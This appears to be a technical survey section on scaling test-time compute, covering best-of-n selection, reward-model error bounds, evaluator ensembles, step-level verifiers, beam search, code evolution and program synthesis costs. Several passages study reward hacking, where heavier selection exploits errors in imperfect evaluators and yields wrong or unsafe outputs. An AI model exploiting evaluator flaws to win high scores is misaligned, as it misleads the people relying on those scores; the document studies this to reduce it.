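Yano and colleagues applied six reward models to the samples that Brown and colleagues had collected, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and generator. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often had the larger variance, and this combination makes accuracy rise and then fall as n grows. Their stopping rule, which needs no labels, fits two normal distributions to the scores seen so far and treats the higher one as the distribution for correct answers. It stops once n passes the estimated crossover, but never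 before 32 samples. The rule raised accuracy and saved samples on data where accuracy would have declined, but it did not improve accuracy on other data. It cannot help on a task where wrong answers score higher on average, because it would treat them as correct.

### The coverage coefficient and evaluator error

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assume nothing about the shape of the score distributions. They start from the evaluator's mean squared error over the generator's answers, ε², and ask how well any selection method could do. The answer depends on the coverage coefficient, which measures how much likelier a system must make the good answers. If π(y) is the probability that the generator gives answer y, and π*(y) is its probability under an ideal selector, the coefficient is

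C = the average of π*(y)/π(y) over answers drawn from π*.

On a task with right and wrong answers, an ideal selector returns only the generator's correct answers. If the generator is correct with probability p, this selection makes each correct answer 1/p times as likely, so C = 1/p. The name is confusing because C grows as the generator gets cruder, while coverage in the usual sense shrinks.

Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection method there are cases in which it falls short of the ideal by at least ¼√(Cε²), no matter how many samples it draws. With p = 1% and ε = 0.04, the shortfall is at least 10 percentage points of accuracy. If all the evaluator's errors fall on 1% of the answers, an average squared error of 0.0016 overall becomes 0.16 on that 1%, so the evaluator could be off by 0.4 on the answers that matter. A generator that is four times cruder needs an evaluator with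 half the error to keep the same guarantee.

For best-of-n itself, leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most about

C/n + ε√n.

The first term falls as n grows because a good candidate is more likely to appear. The second rises because best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as likely, so errors in a fraction 1/n of the answers can dominate the result. With C = 100 and ε = 0.001, the terms are equal at n ≈ 2,150 and add up to about 0.09. At n = 100,000 the total is about 0.32. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss grows as ε√n, so a better proof could not remove the second term in general.

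The number of candidates, n, controls both how many answers the system searches and how far it trusts the evaluator's highest scores, so it can't search more answers without also trusting those scores more. An alternative called inference-time pessimism separates the two with a form of rejection sampling close to von Neumann's. An answer with score r gets the weight (r − λ)/β, or zero if that is negative. β sets how cautious the system is, and the system chooses λ so that the weights average 1 over the candidates. It then accepts each candidate with a probability proportional to its weight, considering them one at a time.

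Suppose 90% of answers score 0, 9% score 0.5 and 1% score 1, and β = 0.02. Then λ is 0.35, and the weights are 0, 7.5 and 32.5. The system returns a top-scoring answer about a third of the time and a middle-scoring one about two-thirds of the time. Best-of-1,000 would almost always return a top-scoring answer, so it would do very badly if those scores were errors. Under the pessimistic rule, the proportions stay the same as n grows, and extra samples only help the system approximate them. With the right β, the rule's shortfall matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, but that β depends on C and ε, which users rarely know.

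Huang and colleagues compared the two methods with up to 8,192 samples per question, using a small model, Phi-3-Mini, as the generator. On grade-school mathematics with the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single sample, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the two strongest reward models, best-of-n came out slightly ahead, and many of the differences across tasks were within the margin of error. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic method, because the researchers tuned β but not n. The theory predicts small gains on tasks with right and wrong answers, because best-of-n is already nearly optimal there with the best choice of n, so pessimism mainly protects against choosing n badly.

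### Penalties, soft selection and caps

Block also co-wrote a later paper, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which calls this method too conservative because it limits all departures from the generator's usual answers equally. Yu, Wu and Block instead lower the scores of answers that look unfamiliar. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of its prediction error from each answer's score.

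Yu and colleagues trained the network only on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, then tested it on GSM8K and two harder sets. The table shows accuracy when a 3-billion-parameter Llama model generates 512 samples per question.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Score minus penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

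The combination worked best on the familiar problems. On the harder sets, ignoring the reward model and returning the most familiar-looking answer worked better. On BigBench-Hard, the reward model alone reached 17.3% accuracy at a smaller n but lost nearly all of it as n grew.

Some of the improvement may come from formatting. In one of their examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th, probably because the answer ignored the required format. The penalty is also a particular risk with crude generators. If correct answers are rare, they may look unfamiliar too, and the penalty would discard the answers that the extra samples were meant to find.

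Another compromise is soft selection, which draws a candidate at random with probability proportional to exp(β × score). A higher score makes a candidate more likely to be chosen but doesn't guarantee it. A larger β favors high scores more strongly, and the limit as β grows is best-of-n. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking…*, tested soft selection on a simulated robot arm. A model proposes up to 75 short sequences of movements, and the evaluator simulates each one and scores it for safety and progress. The researchers deliberately put errors into the evaluator's simulation but not into the world where the robot acts.

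Without such errors, going from 1 candidate to 75 raised the rate of safely completed tasks from 43.8% to 49.8% and cut safety violations from 10.3% to 4.5%. With them, completion reached only 47.0% and violations fell only to 9.1%. A rule that first discarded every movement predicted to be unsafe still chose some unsafe movements that the evaluator had rated safe. It did so in 95 decisions with 5 candidates and in 161 with 75, because more candidates gave the evaluator more chances to make that mistake.

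Soft selection raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulated arm responded too weakly, and from 47.8% to 52.2% when it responded too strongly. With errors in the predicted positions of objects, the gain was only 1.3 points. Each figure comes from 600 attempts and the best of several values of β, so chance could account for much of the improvement. Oddly, soft selection with a faulty evaluator beat best-of-75 with a faultless simulation. The evaluator looks only five steps ahead, so even a faultless simulation may predict task completion poorly. Changing the relative weights of safety and progress helped in one group of tasks but made results worse overall when the arm responded too weakly.

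The simplest remedy is to limit n, the number of answers sampled, and Gui and colleagues tested a way to tell when that is necessary. For 13 reward models and five kinds of task, with 32 answers per question, they checked whether the answers in the top eighth of scores were correct more often than average. This was true in 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task. The six exceptions were all in programming. In one of them, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and then fell by 5.9 points by n = 32. In three others, accuracy fell with each extra sample from the start. The largest loss was 17 points.

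For the six failing combinations, capping n and soft selection each gained 9.2 points over best-of-32 on half of the data, with the cap chosen from the other half. The check on top scores predicted where a cap would help, but an ordinary measure of how often the reward model ranks a correct answer above a wrong one did almost as well. These results suggest that best-of-n is usually safe at n = 32 and that standard tests catch most of the exceptions. They don't show that it is safe at n = 1,000, because the top thousandth of the scores barely affects a sample of 32.

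### Combining evaluators

Combining scores from several evaluators helps only if the evaluators make different errors. Evaluators also differ in quality, and a plain average gives the bad ones as much weight as the good ones. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) presents Weaver, a system that uses very few labelled answers to estimate how reliable each evaluator is.

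Weaver turns each evaluator's scores into verdicts, drops the least useful evaluators, and counts how often each pair accepts the same answer. If the errors of evaluators i and j are independent, they both accept an answer with probability

pτ<sub>i</sub>τ<sub>j</sub> + (1 − p)f<sub>i</sub>f<sub>j</sub>.

Weaver estimates p from a small labelled sample, about 1% of the questions, which leaves only the acceptance rates unknown. With enough evaluators, there are more equations than unknowns, and Weaver finds the rates that fit the equations best. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each answer is correct. Suppose p = 0.2, one evaluator has τ = 0.9 and f = 0.3, and another has τ = 0.8 and f = 0.1. If both accept an answer, the odds that it is correct are 0.25 × 3 × 8 = 6, which is a probability of about 86%.

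Saad-Falcon and colleagues drew 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B and used 33 open models as evaluators. The figures are averages over four sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Plain average of ten highly rated reward models | 69.1% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Single highest-rated reward model | 72.7% |
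| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect selection | 91.9% |

Weaver combined the scores of several evaluators, none of them strong by itself, and closed about four-fifths of the gap between taking the first answer and perfect selection. A 400-million-parameter model trained to imitate the combined scores kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy with a tiny fraction of the compute. Weaver did worse on a set of harder contest problems, where few of the answers were correct. Adding more evaluators brought diminishing gains, which the researchers attribute to biases the evaluators share.

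The calculation becomes inaccurate when evaluators share biases. In the example above, suppose the first evaluator also accepts every wrong answer that the second accepts. Together they then accept 10% of wrong answers instead of 3%, and the chance that an answer they both accept is correct falls from 86% to 64%. Weaver would still calculate a figure close to 86% if it assumed independence.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what shared errors do to best-of-n. If J evaluators have errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the error of their mean score has variance

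v = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

This is the formula behind Kohli's effective number of judges, and its value never falls below ρσ². Picking the highest-scoring of n candidates inflates the winner's score by at most √(2v log n) on average, if extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. With σ = 1, ρ = 0.4 and n = 1,000, this upper bound is 3.7 for one evaluator and 2.7 for five, and it approaches about 2.4 as more are added.

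The size of the shared error cannot be estimated from the evaluators' scores alone. If every evaluator overrates long answers by the same amount, the scores are the same as if long answers really were that much better. Disagreement between evaluators measures only the errors they do not share, so it can be low even when the shared error is large. Finding the shared error requires an outside measure of quality, such as an exact check of the answers. The errors in that measure must be independent of the evaluators' errors, because any error they have in common will stay hidden.

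In a test on 120 grade-school problems with 32 candidates each, Afrin and Shihab found that averaging five evaluators chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than using a single evaluator (uncertainty range 0.3 to 5.8). Five other ways of combining or choosing evaluators did no better than the plain average. Weaver did much better than plain averaging, but under very different conditions, with 33 evaluators of widely varying quality and a generator that was usually right. Afrin and Shihab's generator solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, and 59% of the problems had no correct candidate, so even a much better weighting of their five evaluators would have been hard to detect.

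## Checking partial candidates and feeding results back

So far, the evaluator has judged only finished candidates. But proofs, programs and calculations consist of steps, and checking each step as the generator proposes it can make even a very crude generator useful.

Suppose a solution has ten steps and the generator gets each one right one time in ten. A whole attempt is correct with probability 10<sup>−10</sup>, so a system that checks only finished attempts needs about 10 billion of them on average. If the system can check each step exactly before starting the next, it needs an average of ten proposals per step, or about 100 for the whole solution.

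Errors in the partial check compound over the steps. Suppose the check accepts every right step and 5% of wrong ones. If 100 of 1,000 proposals for a step are right, it accepts those 100 and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so an accepted step is right 69% of the time. The chance that all ten accepted steps are right is 0.69<sup>10</sup>, or about 2%. To raise that chance to 90%, the check would have to accept only about 0.12% of wrong steps.

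Even the 5% check is valuable if the system can also check finished solutions exactly. Building one solution takes about 69 proposals, and about one finished solution in 41 is correct, so the system needs roughly 2,800 proposals to find a correct one. The partial check keeps that number manageable, and the exact check then rejects any incorrect solutions that get through.

False rejections do more harm when they are permanent. If the check rejects a correct step 5% of the time at random, the generator can propose the step again, and the average number of proposals rises only from 100 to 105. If it always rejects the same 5% of correct steps, a given correct path has only about a 60% chance of surviving all ten checks, and more sampling cannot recover a rejected path. Alternative paths can make up for this. If there are two correct ways to do each step and the errors are independent, there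 is a 97.5% chance that every step keeps at least one of them.

### What a partial check has to know

*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines an exact partial check as one that accepts an unfinished string if and only if some continuation would make it valid. In the paper's simplest example, the only valid string is D zeros, and the generator picks each digit by a fair coin toss. On average, checking only finished strings takes 2<sup>D</sup>·D calls to the generator, while checking every digit takes 2D. For 20 digits, that is about 21 million calls compared with 40.

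An exact check on partial candidates can be as hard to build as the original problem is to solve. Botta and colleagues give the example of the knapsack problem, which asks for a selection from a list of whole numbers that adds up to a given total. Checking a finished selection only requires adding up its numbers, but finding one is NP-hard, meaning that a fast general method could be used to solve quickly every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. An exact partial check would have to determine whether the remaining numbers can make up the difference. With such a check, a program could solve the problem by deciding on one number at a time, so the check must also be hard to compute.

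The check may also need information about the generator. In another of their constructions, the generator can finish a string correctly only after one secret prefix of D − 1 digits. Any prefix could in principle be completed to a valid string, so a check based only on the rule for valid strings accepts every prefix and doesn't help find the secret one.

Checking whether a step is correct is often easier than checking whether it leads to a solution, but a correct step can be useless. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that restates the problem, which is correct but makes no progress. Researchers therefore train both process reward models, which estimate whether a step is correct, and value models, which estimate the chance that the generator will reach a correct answer from that point.

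### A bound on the whole from its steps

Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove a bound on how step errors add up for their system of critics and a comparator. At each of L steps, the system draws k proposals, and each has at least a probability α of being good, meaning that it is correct and makes progress. The system asks a critic about each proposal m times and discards it after any rejection. The critic never rejects a good proposal and rejects a bad one with probability at least β per call. The comparator then judges each surviving pair r times, choosing a good proposal over a bad one with probability at least ½ + σ. The chance that the whole solution fails is at most

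L × [(1 − α)<sup>k</sup> + k²(1 − β)<sup>m</sup>e<sup>−2rσ²</sup>].

The first term in the brackets is the chance that no proposal is good, and the second is an upper bound on the chance that a bad one is selected. Multiplying by L works even if the steps depend on each other, because the chance that at least one step fails is never more than the sum of each step's chance of failing.

The opening example has ten steps and α = 0.1. If the critic catches a bad step only half the time, then with 73 proposals per step and 24 critic calls per proposal, the probability of failure is at most about 0.8%, even if the comparator contributes nothing. A weak critic can therefore be enough for a reliable result, though this requires 730 proposals and up to 17,520 critic calls.

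As with repeated judge calls, extra critic calls help only if each has a fresh chance of catching a bad step. The bound is also uninformative when the chance of failure per step is above 1/L. In the example with 5% false acceptance, that chance is 31%, so the bound on the chance of failure over ten steps exceeds 100%.

### Backtracking

A system can also recover from errors in the partial check by undoing steps. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of how a system that never undoes steps can go wrong. In one, the generator writes *a*, *b* or *c* with equal probability, and any string without a *c* is valid. If the partial score overrates strings ending in *a* by 10% but is otherwise correct, a system that weights each letter by its score writes *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 100 letters, this adds about two extra *a*'s,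 less than ordinary chance variation. Over 10,000 letters, it adds 238, nearly five times the standard deviation, so the output hardly resembles a fair sample. Every string is still valid, so the error matters only when a system needs a representative sample.

In the other example, the score always lags one step behind. Every possible next step gets the same score, so the score can't guide a system that only moves forward. One step later, it shows whether the last choice was good, but only a system that can backtrack can use that information.

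The method, VGB, treats generation as a random walk on a tree of partial answers. Each move either adds a step or removes the last one. The weight of adding a step is the generator's probability for that step times the score of the result, and the weight of going back is the score of the current partial answer. Suppose the current score is 0.2 and two equally likely next steps would lead to scores of 0.3 and 0.1. The weights are then 0.15 and 0.05 for going forward and 0.2 for going back, so on average half of the moves from here go back. If both next steps led to scores of only 0.05, 80% would.

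If the final check is exact, errors in the intermediate scores affect only how long the walk takes to visit finished answers in the right proportions. Multiplying each weight by the generator's probability of reaching the current partial answer gives every link in the tree the same weight in both directions. In the long run, a walk on such a tree visits each point in proportion to the total weight of its links. A finished answer has only one link, whose weight is the generator's probability of that answer times its final score, so its share of visits relative to other finished answers does not depend on the intermediate scores.

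With exact scores, the walk moves back as often as forward, so it needs about H² moves to advance H steps. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if the intermediate scores are wrong by at most a constant factor, the total work grows as about H³, and that a refinement lowers this to H². Without partial checks, the work can grow exponentially. If the scores are accurate only on average, their guarantee is weaker and needs about H⁵ moves.

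The measured benefits are modest so far. When Rohatgi and colleagues used VGB to generate test cases for a Python function, their lengths were closer to the right distribution than with a forward-only method, but their variety barely changed. The improvements mostly required extra computation. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) extends the method to generating images and planning the movements of several robots. In those tasks, the method's results kept improving with more computation after those from one-way guidance had stopped improving.

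Botta and colleagues tested a simpler rule, which erases a fixed number of symbols whenever a trained check rejects the text so far. The task was to complete strings of brackets so that every bracket closes properly. When a small model continued from points where it had previously been about to make a mistake, it produced a valid string 33% of the time. Going back one symbol first raised this only to 37%, but going back eight raised it to 79%, evidently because the model had got into difficulty well before its first actual error.

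When CodeLlama wrote test cases, a more practical task, 71.4% of the requested cases were correct and distinct with backtracking, compared with 66.0% with the best ordinary sampling. The 66.0% figure has a standard error of 4.2 points, so chance could explain the difference.

### Guided search against plain sampling

Most systems that use partial checks use beam search. It keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, extends each in several ways, scores all the extensions and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with independent sampling, using two 7-billion-parameter models on GSM8K and MATH. They measured coverage among each method's finished solutions.

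With one finished solution per problem, beam search was ahead, in some cases by more than 20 points, but with 32 it was behind in every case. On MATH it trailed by about 20 points with a value model and nearly 30 with a process reward model. It also used more computation, because it generated eight extensions for each one it kept. The deficit was larger on harder problems, where guidance should be most useful. With the value model, it grew from 3 points on the easiest level of MATH to 24 on the hardest, or 33 when the training data excluded the hardest level.

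The main cause was bad selection. In 77–89% of the failed searches guided by a value model, the generator had at some stage produced at least one partial solution that could still lead to a correct answer, but the search kept none of these. Soft selection, which adds randomness, made the search more likely to keep at least one. On MATH, the best of three settings was the one that relied least on the scores. The value model's scores estimate probabilities, so they range from 0 to 1, and at that setting a partial solution with the highest possible score was only about 10% more likely to be drawn than one with the lowest. Choosing eight of 64 partial solutions almost at random therefore worked better than keeping the top eight, probably because the top eight tended to share the same mistake.

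Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, explain part of the problem with the same extreme-value argument that applies to best-of-n. Suppose one candidate is right, its true quality exceeds that of the others by Δ, and the scores have normal errors with standard deviation σ. The largest error among the wrong candidates outweighs this advantage beyond about

1 + exp(Δ²/(2σ²))

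candidates. The limit is about 3 candidates when Δ/σ is 1, 8 when it is 2, and 91 when it is 3. This is a cautious estimate, because beam search keeps several candidates and the right one need only be among them.

Dalal and colleagues tested beams of up to four partial solutions on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. When a process reward model scored the partial solutions, the widest beam raised the accuracy of three small models by 3.4 to 8.9 points. When the score was instead how likely the model was to generate the text, accuracy did not change for one model and fell by 3.9 and 5.4 points for the other two. Improving the evaluator therefore helped much more than widening the search.

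Other comparisons had mixed results. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026), beam search solved 51.8% of MATH problems and best-of-n solved 42.4%, each with 64 evaluator calls per problem. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) reports that guided search did not beat best-of-n on 23 mathematical reasoning problems, despite using more computation. The partial scores became less reliable as solutions grew longer, which harmed the search but not best-of-n, because it scored only complete solutions.

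Fadeeva and colleagues reversed the result by making the guidance less strict. Their method scores each proposed step with a process reward model and a value model, multiplies the two scores, and accepts the step with a probability equal to that product raised to a power α. With α = 10, a product of 0.95 gives a 60% chance of acceptance, and a product of 0.8 gives 11%. After five rejections, the method picks one of the five proposals at random, favouring those with high scores. It builds five solutions this way and returns their most common answer. The table shows average accuracy for a small Qwen model on five sets of questions in mathematics, science, common sense and logic.

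| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 47.9% |
| Most common answer of 25 | 56.2% |
| Most common answer of 25, weighted by the evaluator | 59.4% |
| Beam search by step correctness | 46.0% |
| Beam search by chance of eventual success | 58.7% |
| The same, with a vote among the finished solutions | 60.7% |
| Random acceptance, α = 10 | 63.1% |

Beam search by step correctness did worse than a single unguided attempt. It failed mainly outside mathematics, the subject the process reward model was trained on. Scoring the chance of eventual success instead recovered 12.7 points, whereas random acceptance beat the best beam search by only 2.4 points. That 2.4-point advantage also depends on α, which the researchers varied on the same questions. With α = 1, random acceptance reached 59.5%, about the same as weighted voting. Checking partial candidates can therefore beat plain sampling,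 but the search must allow for errors in the scores, and the scores must measure progress as well as correctness.

### Counterexamples as feedback

Checking a partial candidate helps the system decide which steps to keep. An evaluator can also give the generator information for its next attempt. In counterexample-guided synthesis, which Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues introduced in 2006, the evaluator returns an input on which the proposed program fails.

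Suppose the specification is to return the larger of two whole numbers, x and y. The generator lists programs in a fixed order: x, y, x + y, x − y, "if x < y then x, else y", and "if x < y then y, else x". It proposes the first program that is right on every example collected so far. The evaluator then either finds an input where that program is wrong or proves that none exists.

| Round | Proposed program | Counterexample | Correct output |
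|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | x = 0, y = 1 | 1 |
| 2 | y | x = 1, y = 0 | 1 |
| 3 | x + y | x = 1, y = 1 | 1 |
| 4 | if x < y then y, else x | none | |

In the fourth round, the generator skips x − y and "if x < y then x, else y" without sending them to the evaluator, because both fail on the first counterexample. Each counterexample rules out every program that fails on its input, and running a program on a few stored examples takes much less computation than proving it correct for all inputs. If each counterexample eliminates half of the remaining wrong programs, about 20 are enough to rule out the wrong programs among a million candidates.

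The saving depends on how many candidates each counterexample rules out. At a password prompt, a failed attempt rules out only that password, so the search would be no faster than ordinary enumeration. If the evaluator records a wrong output for some input, the generator will never propose the correct program, just as a permanent false rejection blocks a correct path. If the evaluator misses a counterexample that exists, the system returns a wrong program.

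The search can also find only programs that are on its list of possible programs. If none of them used "if" or an equivalent operation, the three counterexamples would eliminate them all. The search would then end without an answer, but it would show that the list needs to change.

### Code evolution and simple baselines

Code evolution passes earlier programs and their scores back to a language model. A typical system keeps a collection of scored programs, shows the model some of the best or most unusual ones, asks for an improvement, runs the result and adds it to the collection. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve and Sakana AI's open-source ShinkaEvolve both work this way.

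Feedback should help most when a program can improve in stages. Suppose a good program needs four changes, and the model finds each with probability 10% per attempt. Independent sampling finds all four together once in 10,000 attempts on average. A system that recognises and keeps each change needs about 40 attempts if it looks for them one at a time. The arithmetic is the same as in the opening. Here the program's score is the partial check, so the method works only if each change improves the score by itself.

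*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested how much the elaborate machinery adds. It used nine problems, such as packing circles into a square, on which AlphaEvolve's developers had searched for better mathematical bounds, and gave each method $20 per problem. One baseline drew independent programs from Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept the best. The other drew a batch, showed the model a random selection of the programs that had run successfully, regardless of score, and drew another batch.

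Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Both counts include two problems where all three methods found the same bound. ShinkaEvolve's extra components had no clear advantage at this budget, but the results do not show that sequential sampling is better, because many of the differences were small and the researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem. The baselines were also faster, taking one to three hours per problem, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten.

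The scores were generally close, except on the problem of finding how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve had found an arrangement of 593, while both baselines reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown but probably much larger, and it may have had more expert guidance, so we can't tell from the gap which of these mattered.

Gideoni and colleagues also used the methods to design ways of combining language model calls to solve contest mathematics problems. The designs that the search methods selected did worse on new problems than majority voting. The methods had scored each design on only three runs through the problems, so the winner was often a lucky design, as with any selection by a noisy score. After ten runs, ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling showed no clear difference.

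Evolution does better than best-of-n in *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares Using Language Models* (Pirazzini and Lange, 2026). Least squares is the standard method of fitting a line or a more complex linear model to data, and the researchers wanted a faster program for particular kinds of data. ShinkaEvolve, which Lange co-developed, generated 200 programs per task for about $10. On the task where the researchers compared it with best-of-n, its program was 1.71 times as fast as the starting program and the best independent sample was 1.48 times as fast, so the evolved program was 1.16 times as fast as the sampled one.

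The task may explain the difference. On a similar task, the evolved program combined a new stopping rule, a different way of compressing the data, a smaller compressed size and several low-level optimisations. Each made the program faster, so the system could find them one after another. Even so, independent sampling achieved about two-thirds of the improvement over the starting program, and one comparison is weak evidence of how large the advantage would be elsewhere.

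*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) found a similar advantage when GPT-5 proposed ideas for training a small language model. Evolutionary search and best-of-n performed about equally on the first batch of 80 ideas, but evolutionary search did better on the next two batches, when it could build on earlier results.

### How much to share

Feedback makes attempts depend on each other, which can lead them all in the same wrong direction. Wang, Chen and colleagues studied this trade-off in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), using 12 long tasks that included formal proofs and fast code for graphics processors. An automatic scorer could evaluate every attempt. Agents in a team posted their findings on a shared forum, and the team's best submission counted as its result.

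Ten separate teams of ten agents beat 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and did 27% better on average across all 12. They also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried one. Adding a manager to assign the work made teams worse.

If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 100 draws is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.5 above it. Grouping the 100 agents into teams of ten therefore improves the expected best result only if sharing raises the average by more than about one standard deviation, assuming that teams vary as much as individuals. On a task of classifying points in a network, sharing raised the average by 2.3 standard deviations. A single team of 100 gives only one draw, so there is no best result to select, and on all four tasks its average score was lower than that of a team of 64.

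### Ceilings set by how a problem is posed

On some of the nine mathematical problems, all the methods reached almost the same bound, which suggests that the search method was no longer the limit. Gideoni and colleagues tested this on a problem about functions and their Fourier transforms, where smaller bounds are better. The previous record was 0.3523, and AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines had all improved it to 0.3521. They then restated the problem to make it easier to optimise and allowed a larger class of functions. This let ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reach 0.3482 with the same $20 budget, a further improvement about 20 times as large as the first.

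The old statement permitted only one class of functions, so no generator could offer a function outside it as a candidate. Feedback could not reveal the omission, because the evaluator never scored anything outside the class. The researchers removed the limit themselves, rather than the search doing so.

Hints in the prompt can have a similar effect by making some candidates much more likely. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for circle packing suggests circles of different sizes, larger ones towards the centre, and particular optimisation tools. With these hints, the system reached its best previously reported bound in all three runs, and with a minimal prompt it did so in one of three. Six runs are weak evidence, since chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable to the hints one time in five. But if only one of two systems receives such hints, a comparison between them partly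 measures the prompt writer's contribution.

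## Program synthesis and the price of cheap proposals

The $20 budgets in the code evolution experiments covered only computation, because a program could score every candidate. In many other uses, a person reviews whatever passes the automatic check, and their time can cost far more than all the earlier steps.

### The cost of one correct answer

Let c<sub>g</sub> be the cost of generating one candidate, c<sub>v</sub> the cost of checking it automatically and c<sub>h</sub> the cost of a human review. As before, a = τp is the chance that a candidate is correct and accepted, and s = τp + f(1 − p) is the chance that the evaluator accepts it at all. A correct, accepted candidate takes 1/a tries on average, and those tries send s/a candidates to the reviewer. If the reviewer makes no mistakes, one correct answer costs on average

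(c<sub>g</sub> + c<sub>v</sub>)/a + c<sub>h</sub>·s/a.

The ratio s/a is one divided by the precision of acceptance. Low precision limits how often the system succeeds if there is no reviewer, and increases the amount of review needed for each success if there is one.

Suppose an automatic check costs $0.001, accepts every correct candidate and accepts 1% of wrong ones, and a review costs $50.

| | Crude generator | Strong generator |
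|---|---|---|
| Solve rate | 0.1% | 50% |
| Cost per attempt | $0.01 | $5 |
| Generation and automatic checks per correct answer | $11.00 | $10.00 |
| Candidates reviewed per correct answer | 10.99 | 1.01 |
| Review per correct answer | $549.50 | $50.50 |
| Total per correct answer | $560.50 | $60.50 |

The two generators cost almost the same before review. Among the crude generator's candidates that reach the reviewer, ten out of every eleven are wrong, and each wrong one costs $50 to reject.

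If the evaluator were exact and nobody had to review its verdicts, the crude generator would cost $11 per correct answer and the other $10, so a small change in prices could make the crude one cheaper. At half a cent per attempt, for example, it would cost $6. With the original evaluator and a reviewer, the same discount would only lower its total from $560.50 to $555.50. Even at that price, it is cheaper with review only if f is below about 1 in 12,500. Dropping the review while f is still 1% would leave ten of every eleven delivered answers wrong.

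A second automatic check can recover most of the difference. Suppose it costs $1 per candidate, keeps every correct candidate and rejects 99% of the wrong ones that passed the first check. The crude generator's total then falls to about $77. The new check costs a thousand times as much per candidate as the first, but it runs on only 11 candidates per correct answer.

### Random edits and an equivalence proof

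Superoptimization is a form of program synthesis that can work without human review. It looks for the fastest sequence of machine instructions that does the same thing as an existing program. The existing program is the specification, so a theorem prover can check whether a candidate matches it on every possible input.

*Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) describes STOKE, a system whose generator makes random edits to a candidate program. Each edit changes an instruction's operation or one of its operands, swaps two instructions, or replaces an instruction with a random one or a blank. STOKE keeps every edit that improves the candidate's score and some that worsen it, which helps it escape dead ends.

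The prover could handle fewer than 100 candidates a second, too few for a random search. STOKE could run almost 500,000 tests a second, so it tested each candidate first, on 32 inputs by default, and called the prover only when the candidate passed every test. Each failed proof produced a counterexample, which STOKE added to the tests. After a few of these additions, the tests predicted the prover's result well.

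The tests also guided the search, because the score counted how many bits of the output were wrong. An improved version of the score gave most of the credit for a correct value in the wrong place. Without that change, the search did barely better than random guessing in the same time. The processor had nearly 400 operations, which allows about 4 × 10<sup>28</sup> sequences of 11 instructions before choosing operands. The search therefore had to find correct parts one at a time.

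One such sequence of 11 instructions performs a multiplication step in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. It ran 1.6 times as fast as the output of a standard compiler at full optimisation and slightly faster than an expert's handwritten version. STOKE found a single hardware instruction that did the work of the compiler's four multiplications. The search took at most an hour on a cluster of 40 dual-core machines.

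STOKE failed to build a program from scratch for three of 25 bit-manipulation tasks. One of the three was to round a number up to the next power of two. In binary, the right answer contains a single 1, so a program that always returns zero is wrong by one bit and scores almost perfectly. The search got stuck near such programs, though the prover would have rejected them. STOKE could still speed up the original programs when it started from them, but it worked only on code without loops.

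*Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016) criticises STOKE's generator because its edits don't depend on the program being optimised or improve with experience, and argues that the generator should be learned. When a proof replaces human review, though, a better generator only reduces the computation needed.

### From a million programs to one long attempt

AlphaCode, the 2022 system from the start of this report, had no proof to rely on. It could use the hidden tests only ten times per problem, so they played a role similar to a human reviewer's. On average, 0.73% of its largest model's programs passed the example tests, so a million samples left about 7,300 candidates for ten submissions. Grouping programs by their outputs to choose which to submit raised the share of validation problems solved from 31.8% to 34.2%.

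Li and colleagues also entered AlphaCode in simulated contests with and without the limit of ten submissions per problem. With the limit, its average rank was in the top 54.3% of participants, and it made 2.4 submissions for each problem it solved. Without the limit, its average rank improved to the top 48.8%, but it made 28.8 submissions per solved problem. The contests penalized wrong submissions, so the extra attempts added to its penalties.

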